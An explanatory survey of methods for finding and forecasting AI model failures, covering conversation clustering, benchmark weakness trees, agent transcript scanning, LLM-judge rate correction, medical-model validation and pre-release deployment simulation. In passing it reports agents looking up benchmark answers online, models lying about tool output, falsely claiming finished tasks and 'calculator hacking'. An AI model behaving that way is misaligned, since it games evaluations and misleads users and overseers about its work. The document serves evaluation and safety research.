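Several of the studies outside medicine tested repairs. Chen and colleagues chose 500 photographs to match their bear classifier's worst slices and added them to its training data, which raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random photographs instead raised it to 81.7%, so choosing by slice accounted for 2.2 points of the 5.9-point gain.

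Zhang and colleagues improved a detector that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. They fine-tuned it with extra weight on images that matched this description, which raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6. Fine-tuning on all bicycle images without extra weights raised it only to 28.6. They did not test extra weight on another group of difficult bicycle images, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from finding this particular group.

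## Finding recurring failures in language-model transcripts

Developers train language models on vast collections of text and mostly keep the details secret, so an outsider can't check whether a prompt is out-of-distribution. Even the developer would struggle to define the term, because a prompt that nobody has written before may still combine familiar topics and tasks.

Failure is also harder to define. The X-ray classifier had three possible answers, but a request for a cover letter has many acceptable ones, and a bad letter might invent a job, strike the wrong tone or ignore an instruction. Someone therefore has to decide what qualifies as a failure before measuring how often failures occur.

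Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks in a series of steps using tools such as a web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, and that the usual summary, an average pass rate, can hide important details. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking tasks, points out that a single early mistake can cascade through later steps. The step where a run visibly fails may therefore not be the one that contains the mistake.

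### From conversations to named clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its model, Claude. Many later methods use similar steps:

1. **Sample.** The analyst draws a sample of conversations, either at random or with a filter.
2. **Summarise and remove identifying data.** A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
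3. **Embed and cluster.** Another model turns each answer into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then places k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or users.
4. **Name.** A model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description. Another check removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information.
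5. **Measure.** An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output shows a given fault, applies a written definition to each conversation. Clio itself reports the size of each cluster, which is a poor substitute for this step.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49, including $45 for the summaries. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. People who checked 200 summaries of real conversations found 96% of them accurate. Most errors were in long conversations with several requests, where the summary left out some of the requests.

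These figures measure how well Clio identifies topics. A summary of what the user wanted doesn't show whether the model provided it, so an analyst looking for failures has to ask about them directly.

Anthropic clustered conversations to find recurring errors in its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Claude scored how concerning each conversation was, and analysts compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method resembles the search for slices of images, except that Claude's scores took the place of correct labels. On 200 conversations, those scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings.

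Clio can miss a serious fault that occurs only once or twice, because it reports only patterns shared by many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent.

### Clio's successors

Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider who adds conversations to the data can sometimes make the summaries reveal another user's private information. *Urania* (2025) instead uses differential privacy, which limits how much one contribution can change the probability of any output. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) also uses differential privacy, adding noise to cluster sizes and writing summaries only from keywords released under the same guarantee. Both the noise and the minimum cluster sizes make rare faults harder to find.

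In 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use it on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions but never saw the conversations, so errors from badly worded questions were hard to catch. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude.

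Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several problems that affect any search for faults. When asked what the assistant did wrong, Claude will find something in every conversation, however minor, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm. As a result, a cluster labelled "uncritical sycophancy" may contain conversations in which the assistant simply agreed with the user.

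Cluster sizes are unreliable as well. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation can belong to only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to see what each category contains. It also warns against citing Clio's published accuracy for questions about the model's behaviour, because the original tests covered only topics.

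### Clustering the failures

Researchers who already know which runs failed can ask a model to describe each failure and then cluster the descriptions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) embeds each question together with the model's error, because embedding the question alone would mostly group failures by topic. A model may get a history question and a chemistry question wrong for the same reason, such as missing the word "not".

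Many failures don't fit into any large cluster. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on bioinformatics, found 15 clusters containing 54% of the failed attempts, but three of those clusters did not describe a failure of the agent. *ProbeAgent* (2026) produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, about one for every 2.3 failures. One describes agents that transfer a customer to a human and then skip the required closing steps. Descriptions like this are specific enough to test, but a pattern based on two or three cases needs confirmation on new runs.

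A description of failed runs may also fit successful ones. *Gym-Anything* (2026) found that agents abandoned a program's graphical interface for another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The switch may cause failures, or agents may switch more often when a task is hard.

Task difficulty can reverse such a comparison. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 runs by coding agents in which longer runs failed more often overall, but the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for difficulty. Suppose long runs succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while short runs succeed on 90% and 20%. If nine in ten long runs are on hard tasks and nine in ten short runs are on easy ones, long runs succeed 45.5% of the time overall and short runs 83%. A developer who cut runs short in response could make the agent worse.

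*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) searched for failure patterns and measured them in separate steps. It clustered descriptions of failed conversations between cooperating agents, then matched the 16 clusters to four stages at which a conversation can go wrong. A separate model, which did not see the clusters, then judged every run using a prompt written for each stage. Three experts independently labelled runs to check the model's judgments.

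### A tree of weak skills

Benchmark results come with a correct answer or a score for every question, so an analyst can search them for weak skills directly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this in four stages:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. Another model embeds the descriptions.
3. K-means splits the questions into clusters, then splits each cluster again until every branch ends in a single question.
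4. A language model names each branch by summarising the names of the branches below it.

EvalTree then searches the tree from the top. It reports a branch if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both on the whole branch and on every sufficiently large sub-branch. So if a model is weak at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, EvalTree reports "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra".

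Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model answers 49 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score this low only about 2% of the time, so the branch counts as weak. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff shows a language model some questions the tested model got right and some it got wrong, and asks for possible weaknesses. QualEval sorts all the questions into a single layer of skills. On held-out questions, the tested model was least accurate in the areas that EvalTree had identified as weaknesses. EvalTree was also better at recovering weaknesses that the researchers had planted in artificial results. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about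 20 times as much with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

Training on new problems that targeted the weaknesses EvalTree found raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems.

EvalTree doesn't correct for testing many branches, so some weak branches may be due to chance. Because it groups questions by skill, it can also miss a fault that affects many skills a little, such as ignoring the requested format. And a weak branch may reflect a flaw in the benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low in one branch because voters tended to prefer models that complied with toxic requests.

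### Searching agent transcripts

In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce presented a tool for searching agent transcripts. An analyst can ask why an agent fails on a benchmark, and a language model looks for recurring behaviour. According to Transluce, the analyst can then refine a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that an LLM judge applies to every run. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) added a framework for making these analyses verifiable. The plans combine database queries, which always give the same result, with steps in which a model reads transcripts.

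In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used Docent to examine transcripts from four of them. Some agents searched for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some paid for flights with the wrong credit card. The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One agent's setup leaked data, which invalidated its results, and one benchmark told agents not to guess, which led some models to withhold correct answers. A pass rate would not show these problems, since an agent that looks up an answer gets the same score as one that works it out.

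Such examples show that a tool can find real faults, but not how many it misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) compared automated scanners with human labels. The scanners were language models instructed to find four kinds of flaw: access to the answers, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. Clear flaws were so rare in the development transcripts that the researchers had to plant extra ones. On 742 new transcripts without planted flaws, the scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks but missed others. Their performance varied substantially between benchmarks, flaws and scanner models.

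Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts an analyst must check without finding a flaw before concluding that it affects fewer than 5% of them. If the true rate were 5% and the scanner caught half of all flaws, each transcript would have a 2.5% chance of being flagged. The chance of no detections in 120 transcripts would be 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. For the same 5% chance, a human who catches 80% of flaws needs about 75 transcripts. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the same human would need about 3,700.

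Reading some transcripts before writing a scanner can help the analyst decide what to look for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading runs of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and tasks whose results vary widely across repeated attempts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends narrowing the scanner's instructions while reading, then checking them against human judgments on transcripts set aside for that purpose.

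### Uncertainty about a single answer

A system can also look for signs that a single answer is wrong. The best-known method for language models is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper. It samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the steps. Another language model first checks every pair of answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other, so different wordings of one answer count as the same. The score is then

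H = −sum of p_c × log(p_c) over all clusters c

where p_c is the share of answers in cluster c. Suppose a model answers a question about when a drug was approved ten times, with six answers of 1998, three of 1996 and one of 2001. The semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten answers give the same year, it is zero. Some versions, such as the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of just counting.

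The system can score each claim in a long answer separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) samples 25 responses, checks whether each one supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claim, and computes the entropy over those three groups. This entropy can't distinguish a claim that all 25 responses support from one they all contradict, because it is zero in both cases.

Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these are only a subset of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero.

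*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that the share of hallucinated answers with a semantic entropy of zero, where all the samples had the same meaning, ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Scores based on the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can catch some of these errors. On six of seven datasets, the hallucinated answers in this group had a higher median token uncertainty than the correct ones. But between 21% and 56% of them still scored below the median for correct answers.

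*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also found that persistent errors, which remain when someone rephrases the question, are harder to detect from uncertainty and harder to fix than unstable ones. It calls the persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues used that word for unstable errors. A failure pattern is often a persistent error, so low semantic entropy is weak evidence that a model has no failure patterns.

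### Correcting the measured rate

Once the analyst has defined a pattern, an LLM judge can count how often it occurs, but the count will include the judge's own errors. Sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of normal conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate therefore has two parts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

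Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of conversations, the true failure rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3%. In 100,000 conversations, about 1,266 are faulty. The judge correctly flags 1,013 of them and wrongly flags 987 others, so almost half of its 2,000 flags are false.

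The table uses the same judge for faults of different frequencies.

| Faulty conversations in 100,000 | Faults caught | False alarms | Conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 950 | 4.95% | 81% |
| 1,266 | 1,013 | 987 | 2.00% | 51% |
| 100 | 80 | 999 | 1.08% | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 1.01% | 0.8% |

In the last two rows, the fault becomes ten times rarer, but the share of flagged conversations barely changes.

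The corrected rate is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity. With the same observed rate of 2%, a specificity of 98.5% would give a true rate of 0.6%, and a specificity of 98% would give zero. Measuring a specificity of about 99% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 labelled normal conversations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used only three labels to estimate specificity on a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

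*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. It also describes an alternative, PPI++, which combines the judge's results with a random sample labelled by people. PPI++ works like the earlier correction of accuracy estimates, but multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to reduce random error.

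PPI++ needs new human labels for each model the analyst studies. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can reuse the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity, but only if the judge is equally accurate on every model's conversations.

### Agreement between judges and people

How well judges agree with people varies greatly between tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. That is good enough to measure common faults, but a judge with that specificity would flag about 3% of conversations even if none contained the fault. Because the test included only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

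Judges can do far worse on live systems. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handled customers' transactions over several turns caught only about 20% of the known kinds of defect. If a judge caught 20% of all faulty turns and never raised a false alarm, a flagged rate of 10% would mean that half of all turns were faulty. The study treats such figures as rough illustrations, because a judge can recognise a kind of defect and still miss some of the turns that contain it. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing at all, which is very weak evidence about the true rate.

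A judge can also estimate the overall rate nearly correctly while making many individual mistakes. The judge in the study of recommendations made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these partly cancelled out, so its estimate of the overall rate was only 4 percentage points too low. A developer who used the same judge to choose examples for repair would still have to deal with all 24 errors.

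Agreement between the judge and human labellers may be overstated if the labellers saw the judge's answer first. The labelling form in the recommendation study showed the judge's verdict, and the people who checked the test transcripts for Mohl and colleagues could see the scanners' output. However, Mohl and colleagues report that some flaws would have been difficult or impossible for people to find without that output. Labellers could record their own verdict before looking at the judge's, which would keep the comparison fair without losing the flaws that only the judge noticed.

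## Whether failures found in tests predict failures in use

A failure pattern found in test data may be rarer, more common or absent once people use the model. Suppose developers predict from tests that a new chatbot will invent references more often than its predecessor, at a rate of 20 per 100,000 answers. They are right about the type of failure if users receive invented references, about the direction if this happens more often than with the predecessor, and about the rate if the real figure is close to 20. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) apply these three standards to language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Medicine has a longer record of such comparisons, because hospitals can check a model's warnings against what later happened to their patients.

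### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and the reported AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

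Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 cases of sepsis, it would catch about 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 160 false alarms.

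In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. The researchers did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Another likely reason the model was less accurate than claimed is that it used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards looks accurate in the records but is too late to serve as a warning. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the model.

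Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own records. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had just started using the new version. The table shows the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and the share of patients flagged at that threshold who had sepsis.

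| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time Epic's figures were fairly accurate. The second version outperformed the first at all four sites, with an AUROC close to Epic's range or above it. As with outlier scores, though, a good AUROC doesn't show which threshold to use or how many false alarms to expect. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but because sepsis was rarer there, a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Emory or in Oregon.

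The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so of every 100 cases there, the model would have caught 60% of the remaining 70, or 42. All four systems had also fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how well it works without that step.

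### Recalls of medical devices

The sepsis studies compare one product's test results with its later performance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examines many products to see whether manufacturers more often recalled those without a reported clinical test. Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require manufacturers to test them prospectively on people.

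The researchers matched 950 devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported validation, those validated on existing data and those validated in a prospective trial. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 happened within a year of clearance.

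Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. For example, if manufacturers recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of otherwise similar devices without it.

The study doesn't show that validation prevented recalls, because careful manufacturers may both test their devices more and build them better. Recalls also depend on who sells the device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps partly because more people used their products and reported faults. Lee, Kramer and colleagues mention three further limits: they relied on published validation reports, they didn't count software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, and devices cleared after 2022 had little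 time to be recalled. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

A second study, Ren and Caiani (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and also found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so they are not fully independent. Ren and Caiani estimated that incorrect use of a device more than tripled the risk of recall, but the uncertainty interval ran from no effect to about eleven times the risk. If incorrect use does raise the risk, testing the model alone would miss that part of it.

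Neither result meets even the lowest of the three standards, because a test's existence is not evidence that it found the fault that later led to a recall.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers of language models have records of what users actually ask. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used such records to forecast how a new model would behave. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

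1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An LLM judge with a fixed prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two shares.

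The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the others involve misleading the user, such as by lying about a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using the "Thinking" versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, programming sessions and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to ordinary chats with users who let OpenAI use their data.

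Only one case suggests that an audit can identify a failure before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The audit would have found this before release, even though the old conversations didn't contain it. But Williams and colleagues ran this test in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is weak evidence that an audit would notice a rare one. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

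The researchers compared their simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's existing test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, across nine kinds of harmful content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts couldn't reveal a change because no model had given an unsafe answer to any of them. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

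OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) reports that its forecasts of failure rates had a median error of 1.5 times. With an error of that size, a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
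|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the sharp rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. For fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been more accurate than using the simulation's forecast.

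The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in three of the other nine. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The simulation was also more accurate than rate estimates from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers don't treat it as confirmed because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

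OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded them before looking at the results. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts were therefore not made entirely before release. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either alternative.

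### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from the live system. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations / real rate)

Both rates in the first bracket come from replays, so that factor measures the effect of using different conversations. The second factor measures how much the replay differs from the live system. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying old ones gives 8. The factors are then 0.8 and 0.25, so the forecast is a fifth of the real rate, and most of the error comes from the difference between the replay and the live system.

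The largest real errors also followed this pattern. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software generated replies differently from the live system, and they have since fixed this.

Replies that depend on tools are harder to reproduce because a website may have changed since the original conversation, or a file may be gone. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

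The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. With all of it, it did so in 49.5%, which is close to chance. Rates of misbehaviour in replays with GPT-5.4 were also similar to those in real sessions with the same model. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the researchers published forecasts but no measured rates, so the method's ability to predict a new agent's behaviour remains untested.

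### What outsiders can check

OpenAI built the models, ran the replays, wrote the judge's prompts and measured the outcomes. Using the same judge before and after release can also hide the judge's errors. If it misses half of all lies in both sets of replies, both measured rates are half the true rates, and the forecast still looks accurate. The median error of 1.5 times therefore describes how well OpenAI predicted its own measurements, which may differ from the true rates.

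Nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment, because the conversations are private. Outsiders can instead replay WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations and three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, where guessing would give 50%.

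In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were least accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, where errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

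External auditors also can't see the reasoning a model writes before its answer. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. An auditor can therefore make a rough forecast without OpenAI's help but still needs OpenAI's measurements to check it.

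Another company's experience gives limited support to simulation in general. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations to screen its customer-service agents before release. The simulations revealed failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads such calls. Nubank substitutes imitations for any tools that could change a customer's records, so the simulations cannot reveal faults in the systems behind those tools. The bank uses simulation to improve its agents but still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers, so its experience cannot be used to check OpenAI's rates.

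### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model passes all 1,000 trials in a test, its failure rate may still be well above zero. Solving Mohl and colleagues' earlier calculation for the failure rate, with the same 5% chance of being wrong, gives the highest rate that remains plausible after n trials without a failure:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

The rule of three implies that a model with no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the judge recognises every failure.

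Running more trials improves the detection of rare failures only slowly. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million takes about 30 million trials without a failure. A failure that rare has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers vary, so a query that it answers safely once may get a harmful answer on another attempt. If a model answers 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer, even though no single query looks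 dangerous.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues estimate how these grow with the number of queries:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

 log(share of queries that score at least ψ) = a × ψ + b

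4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Step 3 relies on the result, from the statistics of extreme values, that the upper tails of many distributions take one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight.

Suppose −log p is 10 at the threshold for the riskiest 1% of 1,000 test queries and 8 at the threshold for the riskiest 0.1%. If the trend is a straight line on log-log axes, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by 0.8.

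| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |

The first two rows come from the test and the last two from the line.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested whether forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries matched results from 10,000 to 90,000. The queries asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the real value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to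 all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. But a real attacker could use many other sentences. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

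The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use, and that the line stays straight beyond the test. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular model may receive billions of queries a day.

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates the failure rate for a single prompt by using a less safe version of the same model. It blends the logits of the two versions before choosing each word:

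blended logits = α × logits of the original + (1 − α) × logits of the unsafe version

Harmful answers are common when α is low, so a few samples are enough to measure their rate. In experiments with the small model Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of this rate fell roughly linearly as α rose. If 10% of answers are harmful at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the estimate for the original model at α = 1 is 0.1%. The method was as good as ordinary sampling at identifying prompts that occasionally produce harmful answers, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. It could fail if the two versions misbehave in different ways, because blending in the unsafe version would then not make the original's kind of failure more common.

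### Users who change

All these forecasts use past or artificial inputs, and users may behave differently later. Like the accuracy-on-the-line estimates described earlier, the forecasts are reliable only while the relation between old and new data stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour varied considerably from week to week even when the model stayed the same. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of it. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, but users may ask a new model with new abilities for things nobody requested before.

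A replay also stops after one reply, so the user can't react to the new model. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. Stopping after one reply may matter more for deliberate misuse, where people who see one attempt fail will try another. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt.

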